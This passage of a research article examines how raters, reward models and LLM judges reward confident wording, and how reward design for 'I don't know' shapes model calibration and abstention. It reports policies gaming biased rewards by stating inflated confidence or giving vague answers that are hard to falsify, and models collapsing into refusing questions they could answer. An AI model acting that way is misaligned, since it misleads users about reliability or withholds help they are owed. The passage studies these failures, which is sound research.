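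*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from questions where correctness matters less. The researchers removed most questions with an objectively correct answer from seven datasets, used a program to identify recurring differences between the two replies in each pair, and estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a reply's win rate by 14 percentage points. In data from Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.

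This preference doesn't appear in every dataset, however. In PRISM, a dataset in which people discussed contentious topics such as abortion, responses that asserted definitive opinions had a win rate 8 points lower. In another dataset, saying that the answer depends on the person's circumstances made no significant difference. These results are correlations. The HH-RLHF result also doesn't separate honest uncertainty from dodging the question, which raters could reasonably dislike.

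Confident wording can also make raters miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers marked errors in the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive replies. They also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

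Cautious replies got the lowest quality ratings, and assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which causes which, since good replies may sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and the replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so their lower ratings may partly reflect missing information. The errors that crowdworkers overlooked are better evidence of a bias, because the researchers could compare the crowdworkers' judgments with their own check.

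### Reward models and LLM judges

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which had learned from the same four datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by an opening phrase such as "I think it's". The phrases came from 30 templates that language models often produce. The average rewards were:

| Wording | Average reward |
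|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | 0.82 |
| Weakened | −1.86 |

The reward model ranks plain and strengthened wording in the same order as the raters did, but the gaps between its scores are far larger. In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference of 5.89 between plain and weakened wording means that 99.7% of raters would prefer the plain version. The raters' preference was at most about 54.5% to 45.5%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.18. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the raters judged whole texts and the reward model scored fragments unlike anything in its training data. The test therefore shows that the reward model reacts strongly to the wording, but not how much a hedge would lower the score of a complete answer.

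Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers and numerical confidence scores instead. They took pairs from RewardBench, a test in which one reply is known to be better, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. They then appended a random score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and compared four conditions:

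- the original pairs, with no scores;
- the better reply with low confidence against the worse reply with high confidence;
- two copies of the better reply, one with high and one with low confidence;
- two copies of the worse reply, one with high and one with low confidence.

The two models with detailed results, a reward model and a DPO-trained model used as a reward model, usually picked the better reply in the original pairs. They picked the worse reply much more often when it had the high confidence score. When two copies of the same reply differed only in that score, the models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was bad, so better content cannot explain this result.

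The bias has persisted in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the model then leading the RewardBench 2 rankings and the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions from four reasoning and knowledge tests. In their view, a good reward model should rank the possible replies in this order:

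direct and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong.

Under this ranking, raters can rightly prefer a definite answer when it is correct. All five reward models violated the ranking by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new reply, the corrected activation is

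h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the reward no longer depends on how far the activation points in that direction. After the correction, the reward models preferred direct wording on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording where they had ranked a wrong answer first. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers measured how well the confidence label that a reward model preferred (low, medium or high) matched its chance of being right. At full strength, a similar correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The researchers did not train any policies, so they did not measure how much the bias affects a finished chatbot.

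LLM judges show a similar bias, though the evidence on hedging comes from older models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which judges used a question and a reference answer to decide whether a reply was correct. On one set of correct replies, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 73.7% when the replies contained weakeners. The smallest judge, Llama 3 8B, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4-turbo rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

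People who did the same task on 100 replies were right 87.3% of the time with plain wording and 87.0% with weakeners. This suggests that people can ignore hedging when they have the correct answer in front of them, and it supports the idea that raters otherwise use confidence as a clue to correctness. But these people were judging whether a reply was correct, and they might still have preferred the direct wording if asked which reply they liked better.

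### From the reward to the policy

If a biased reward model makes a policy overconfident, models should hedge less after RLHF than before it. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family. The original model and a version trained on example answers both produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while a version trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners. Llama 2's chat models also reversed the pattern of their base models, but they had gone through both example-based training and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chat model was more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. Those models differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence.

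Chatbots in use in 2023 rarely hedged unless asked. Zhou and colleagues found that only 5% of answers to an ordinary prompt contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. Assertive wording also does not necessarily reflect a model's own certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between the assertiveness of a model's explanations and its internal certainty. Neither result shows which training stage is responsible, and newer chatbots may behave differently.

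Leng and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by training their own policies. They started with language models that had learned from example answers and trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In one condition, no training prompts asked for a confidence score, while in another, some did, so the biased reward model also scored the stated confidence. They then tried two corrections.

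The first correction, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers take a preference pair and make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each reply. They then fine-tune the reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(winner, high) − r(winner, low)) − log σ(r(loser, low) − r(loser, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score the winning reply higher when its confidence is high, and the second trains it to score the losing reply higher when its confidence is low. PPO then uses the corrected reward model.

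The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the stated confidence from the policy's reply and score the rest, which gives a reward r.
2. Keep a running average m of these rewards.
3. Rescale the stated confidence to a number s between 0 and 1.
4. Replace the reward with r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average reward is 1. A good answer with a reward of 2 gets an adjusted reward of 2.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9, and 1.4 if it is 0.2. A bad answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.2. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above average and lowers it for those that score below.

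The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. For example, if a model's stated confidence is always 90% and 60% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0.30. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Calibration error and accuracy are averages over six test sets. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the general quality of a chatbot's replies.

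| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.43 | 51.5% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 54.1% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO, confidence also scored | 0.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 54.4% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 53.6% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

The increase from 0.41 to 0.46 is the best evidence here that a reward model's bias can transfer to the policy. Both conditions used the same reward model, but in the second the policy could get a higher reward by stating higher confidence. In that condition, its stated confidence on two of the six test sets carried no information about which answers were right, as would happen if it gave nearly the same score every time.

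The results also support the rival explanation that much of the overconfidence comes from earlier training. The calibration error was already 0.43 before PPO. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but Llama 3's error fell in nine of twelve comparisons across direct answers and answers with written reasoning. This is partly because accuracy rose, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. When Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, answered directly, ordinary PPO raised its error on five of six test sets, but never by more than 0.02.

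Both corrections lowered the calibration error with little effect on accuracy or general quality, but they did not make the policy's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was about 0.55 before PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C, where 0.5 is chance level. The corrections mainly lowered the policy's confidence overall, and not always by enough. On a set of school mathematics problems, the PPO-C policy got only 10% of its direct answers right but stated about 90% confidence on average.

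The formula for PPO-C suggests one reason. For any given answer, the adjusted reward is linear in s, so an extreme score always gives the highest reward. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of a reward of 2 and a 40% chance of a reward of 0, with a running average of 1. The expected adjusted reward is 1.24 if the policy states 60% confidence but 1.40 if it states 100%. A policy that maximises this reward would never report moderate confidence, even when that would be accurate.

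### Vague answers and excessive hedging

Reward models can penalise hedging and still reward vagueness. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, call an answer vague if it makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. Their example is the claim that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". This contains no hedge, but it gives a reader very little to check or act on.

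The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 mostly scientific questions to be vaguer but otherwise as similar as possible in content. They compared the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with those of people. Both groups of models chose the vague version more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs. Adding training pairs in which a vague reply lost reduced this disagreement by 22.8 percentage points.

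Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters are more lenient towards vague statements because such statements are harder to prove false. If so, a policy under pressure to avoid both mistakes and hedges can easily do so by making confident statements too general to be wrong. A developer who measures only how often a model says "I'm not sure" would miss this.

Too much hedging can also lead people to worse decisions. In a game run by Zhou and colleagues, people decided over 50 rounds whether to trust an AI's answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. During the first 20 rounds, the AI hedged on five correct answers for one group and gave five wrong answers with confidence to another. The second group trusted those wrong answers 73% of the time, but still decided well more often over the 20 rounds, at 76% against 66% for the group that saw needless hedges. In the remaining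 30 rounds, the AI's wording always matched its accuracy, and the order reversed. The earlier false confidence had made people less able to use the AI's signals, and they decided well only 86% of the time, against 98% for the group that had seen needless hedges.

Raters sometimes object both to definitive opinions and to refusals to give one. Movva and colleagues report that in PRISM, definitive opinions lowered a reply's win rate by 8 points, while declining to express any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. A reward model that learned only to favor hedging would therefore fit these raters no better than one that learned only to penalize it.

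### How the treatment of ties could matter

No experiment described so far both varied the treatment of ties and measured hedging, so any link between the two is an inference from how the losses work.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a direct reply and a hedged one. The direct reply is better in 40 pairs, the hedged reply in 20, and the two are equally good in the other 40. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish correct facts from incorrect ones, so it can learn only an average reward for each kind of wording from these pairs. Suppose also that if raters have to choose a winner in the equal pairs, 70% pick the direct reply because they like how it sounds.

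| Treatment of the equal pairs | Direct reply's share | Best margin for direct wording |
|---|---|---|
| Half label | 60% | 0.41 |
| Drop the pair | 67% | 0.69 |
| Forced choice | 68% | 0.75 |

Dropping the ties removes the evidence that wording often makes no difference, so the reward model learns a stronger preference for direct replies than it does with half labels. Forcing raters to choose adds their taste in wording to the labels. In this example, forcing a choice is slightly worse than dropping the ties, but it would have been better if only 60% of raters had picked the direct reply.

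The effect could be larger if the reward model can recognise correct answers. Correctness then accounts for most clear wins, so the equal pairs become the model's main evidence about wording. Half labels train it to give both wordings the same reward, while forced choices that favour direct wording 70% of the time train it to give direct wording a reward advantage of 0.85. If the developer drops the equal pairs, the model's preference depends on what it has learned from other data. Chen and colleagues' translation experiment, described earlier, showed that a model trained without ties can develop extreme preferences between outputs of almost equal quality.

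DPO can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. In the earlier formula for DPO's ideal policy, a 60% preference for the direct version of an otherwise identical answer multiplies the odds of that version by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this is a factor of about 58, so a policy that hedged half the time before training would hedge less than 2% of the time afterward. With a half label the factor is 1, and the policy would hedge as often as before. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its likely size.

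Half labels cannot teach a policy when to hedge, though. At most, they stop the reward model from penalising hedges on answers that are equally good. They may do harm when both answers are wrong. Fein and colleagues rank a hedged mistake above a confident one, but a rater who looks only at correctness would call them equally bad, and the resulting half label would train the reward model to score them equally.

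The PPO-M correction also depends on clear labels, because it treats the winner of each pair as deserving high confidence and the loser as deserving low confidence. If a rater had to pick between two correct answers, the loss function would teach the reward model to prefer low confidence on the one the rater rejected. Leng and colleagues reduced this risk by using only pairs with a large gap in quality, so their reward model never learned how much confidence suits equally good answers. A developer could instead ask raters whether the answers in a tied pair are right or wrong, then prefer direct wording for right answers and hedged wording for wrong ones.

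## Giving "I don't know" a middle reward

A model that is unsure of an answer can say "I don't know". This is neither right nor wrong, so a developer who rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones has to decide what reward to give that response. A middle reward resembles a neutral label on a reasoning step, but it also sets how sure a model should be before it answers. Most research on middle rewards uses questions with known answers, so that a program or an LLM judge can grade the model's responses.

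### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −c and abstaining earns a. If the model has a chance q of being right, the expected reward for answering is

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c.

Answering pays when this is greater than a, so the threshold is

q > (a + c) / (1 + c).

With c = 0 and a = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. If a stays at 0, the threshold rises to one half with c = 1 and three quarters with c = 3. A developer can get the same thresholds without penalties by giving credit for abstaining. For example, c = 0 and a = 0.75 also gives a threshold of three quarters.

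Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up facts partly because most tests use c = 0 and a = 0. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth has an LLM judge score replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. (For a threshold of 75% they give a penalty of 2, but the formula requires 3.)

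A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment that tests four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, but it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1.

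Stating the threshold did not make the models cautious enough. When the questions included a threshold of 75% or 90%, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

### Why a reward of zero is not neutral

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like the video training described earlier, GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, then encourages attempts above the average and discourages those below it.

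In a group of eight attempts at a question, each right answer earns +1, each wrong answer −1 and each abstention 0. If six are wrong, one is right and one abstains, the average is −0.625. The abstention is 0.625 above that average, so training encourages abstaining on this question. If six are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is +0.625. The abstention is now below average by the same amount, so training discourages abstaining. The abstention earns 0 in both groups, but its effect changes sign when right and wrong answers are equally common, which matches the threshold of one half.

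A two-valued reward, which gives wrong answers and abstentions the same −1, can discourage abstaining but never encourage it. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, every attempt's reward equals the average, so training changes nothing. If the group contains a right answer, the abstention's reward falls below the average, so training makes abstaining less likely.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two rewards. They trained two small models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering test, and had an LLM judge grade the answers. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of questions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it could consult retrieved documents:

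| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. Roughly a fifth of the answers it replaced with abstentions would have been right, which is consistent with abstaining when an answer is less than 50% likely to be right. On difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the policy trained with this reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the policy trained with the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

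Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty at 1. The formula gives the threshold for each version, and the other columns show the results on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 strikes the best balance, because it had the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. But a reward of 0 trains a policy to maximise that same score, so the comparison favours it. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the reward of +0.5 would score higher, at about 52 against 49. The experiment shows that the middle reward controls how often a policy abstains, but it can't show which setting is right, because that depends on how much harm a wrong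 answer does.

Other researchers also use the middle reward to control abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a policy that can abstain partway through its reasoning, with a fixed reward that determines how often it does so.

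### Models that abstain too much

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the three-valued reward can push a policy into what they call an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining earns an above-average reward in these groups, so the policy learns to abstain before it learns to find right answers. If it eventually abstains in every attempt, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

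Their remedy changes the reward according to the group. If at least one attempt is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns +1. For the first stage of training, they also use a two-valued reward on part of the data, so that the policy learns to answer before it learns to abstain. For Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, the results were:

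| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 26.0 points for KARL and 23.4 for the fixed reward. The fixed reward did worse even on the measure it was meant to maximise, which suggests that its policy had become too cautious. The effect was more severe for Qwen2.5 7B, which abstained on 83.0% of the questions with the fixed reward and saw its share of right answers fall from 23.0% to 11.9%.

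KARL also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven attempts in a group of eight are all answers, each with a chance q of being right. An abstention then earns +1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷, and −1 otherwise. Answering has the higher expected reward when q is greater than (1 − q)⁷, which happens when q is above about 20%. That threshold would be too low for a developer who wants a model to answer only when it is probably right.

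*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the other attempts to adjust how strongly training encourages abstaining. Its method beat the fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce 17 or more wins over a third of the time.

A harsher penalty for mistakes makes a policy more likely to stop answering altogether. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3. A policy that answers every question and is right 40% of the time averages 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4, and it could raise this to 0 by never answering. It would do better by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%, but it would first have to learn which questions those are, which is harder than learning to answer less often across the board.

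Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, prove that training can get stuck this way under certain conditions. As the policy stops answering, it produces fewer answers to learn from. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens at the same rate, so it doesn't pull the policy back. The average reward still rises toward zero, which a developer could mistake for progress.

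They confirmed the collapse by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they kept the hard questions' rewards from influencing training, and the probability stayed at 1.000. A larger model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

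The researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the policy's first word determine whether it answered or refused. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model can collapse, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Penalties that disappear in training

GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can erase the penalty the developer chose. Suppose one of eight attempts is wrong and the other seven abstain. With a penalty of 3, the wrong answer is 2.625 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.99, so its advantage is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, it is 0.875 below the average and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is again −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Right and wrong answers then have equal weight, so training moves toward a threshold of one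 half whatever the penalty.

This helps explain an earlier failure. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model to follow any threshold t stated in its prompt, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. How often the model abstained barely changed with the threshold. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

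He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead traced the failure to dividing by the standard deviation and to penalties that become enormous as t approaches 1. They subtracted the group average without dividing, and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, for example, rewards of +1 and −9 became +0.1 and −0.9, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

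With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model did adjust its behavior to the threshold stated in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the model again behaved much the same at every threshold.

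The model still missed the 90% target on average, and control was weakest on obscure facts. A 30-billion-parameter version met its targets on a hard mathematics competition, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of little-known facts, its accuracy fell short by an average of 37 percentage points out of a possible 45. Users particularly need a model to admit ignorance about obscure facts.

### Scoring stated confidence

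Instead of rewarding abstention, a developer can have the model always answer and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

y − (s − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, it earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. If it states 50%, the average is 0.35. In general, the expected reward is

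q² − (s − q)²,

which is highest when the stated confidence s equals the true chance q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The PPO-C correction described earlier lacks it, because its reward for an answer is always highest at one end of the confidence scale.

A fixed middle reward teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. With c = 1 and a = 0, the model should answer whether it is 60% or 99% confident, and the user can't tell the two answers apart. If the model states its confidence, one user can accept the 60% answer while another, who needs 75%, ignores it.

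Wu and colleagues show how the two approaches are related. They start with a three-valued reward of +1 for right, −1 for wrong and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which has a threshold of t. The model states a confidence s, and the grader counts this as an answer for every threshold up to s and as an abstention for those above it. The average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues use this same reward, so they in effect train their model for every threshold at once.

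Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a deliberate mistake can earn more than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate mistake earns 0. Che and colleagues add that the reward for being right should have more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, the best expected reward is q², where q is the chance of being right. This hardly rises when q is near zero, so the model has little incentive to improve on its hardest questions.

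Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They also tested the trained model on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
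|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one also rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Part of the success on HotpotQA may come from the model learning to notice missing paragraphs, a cue that other questions lack. On those questions, the calibration error was still 0.21.

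Because the model answers every question during training, it can't fall into the abstention trap. When Che and colleagues trained a confidence score on the mixture that had caused the collapse, the model was confident enough to answer about 80% of answerable questions, up from 47%. But they read this confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result may not carry over to confidence stated in words.

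He and colleagues compared their method with that of Damani and colleagues by discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below the target. Averaged over all targets and questions, stated confidence scored higher than their method with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) but lower with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). It also gave coarser control, because the model stated its confidence only in multiples of 10%.

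### Partial answers and different stakes

A long answer can be mostly right and still fall below the threshold for answering. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. With a threshold of 75% for the whole answer, the model should say nothing, even though about 19 of the 20 claims would probably be correct. A reader would usually prefer the biography with the doubtful claims marked or left out.

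Wu and colleagues trained a model to do the first of these. It writes a complete solution to a mathematics problem and gives a confidence for each step, and the interface highlights the uncertain ones. The model learns these confidences only from whether the final answer is right, without labels for the steps. On a hard mathematics test, ignoring the highlighted claims raised the ratio of right claims to wrong ones by a factor of about 1.2, compared with almost no change for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Withholding whole answers helped much more, raising the corresponding ratio for answers by a factor of about 2.2.

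The right penalty also varies between questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. One fixed penalty will make a model too cautious about the acronym or too bold about the elevator. Stating the penalty in the prompt solves this for tests, but as they acknowledge, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the model or its developer has to guess the stakes.

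### When nobody can check the answer

All these rewards depend on knowing whether an answer was right. A question such as "Should I confront my brother about the money?" has no answer key, and "I can't tell from what you've said" may be sensible caution or an evasion. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since a model can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. A grader who sees only the text also may not know what the user meant, and an answer about mobile phones is wrong if the user was asking about landlines.

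Using an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem, because a proper scoring rule then rewards the model for predicting the judge's verdict. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong answers that sound careful. The judge will accept 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of such careful-sounding answers, so the model earns the most reward by stating 44% confidence. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, partly for this reason.

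A person therefore has to judge whether abstaining was right, and an ordinary comparison is a poor way to collect that judgment. A rater who sees an answer beside "I don't know" may pick the answer because it looks useful, without knowing whether it is true. Raters' dislike of uncertain wording adds to this bias. The rater needs to know how likely the answer is to be right and how badly a mistake would affect the user.

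With that information, even a tie would be useful. Suppose a rater learns that answers like this one are right 75% of the time and calls the answer and the abstention equally good. By the threshold formula, this rater considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good. A developer could collect such judgments for medical, legal and everyday questions and set a separate penalty for wrong answers in each area, instead of one middle reward for all.
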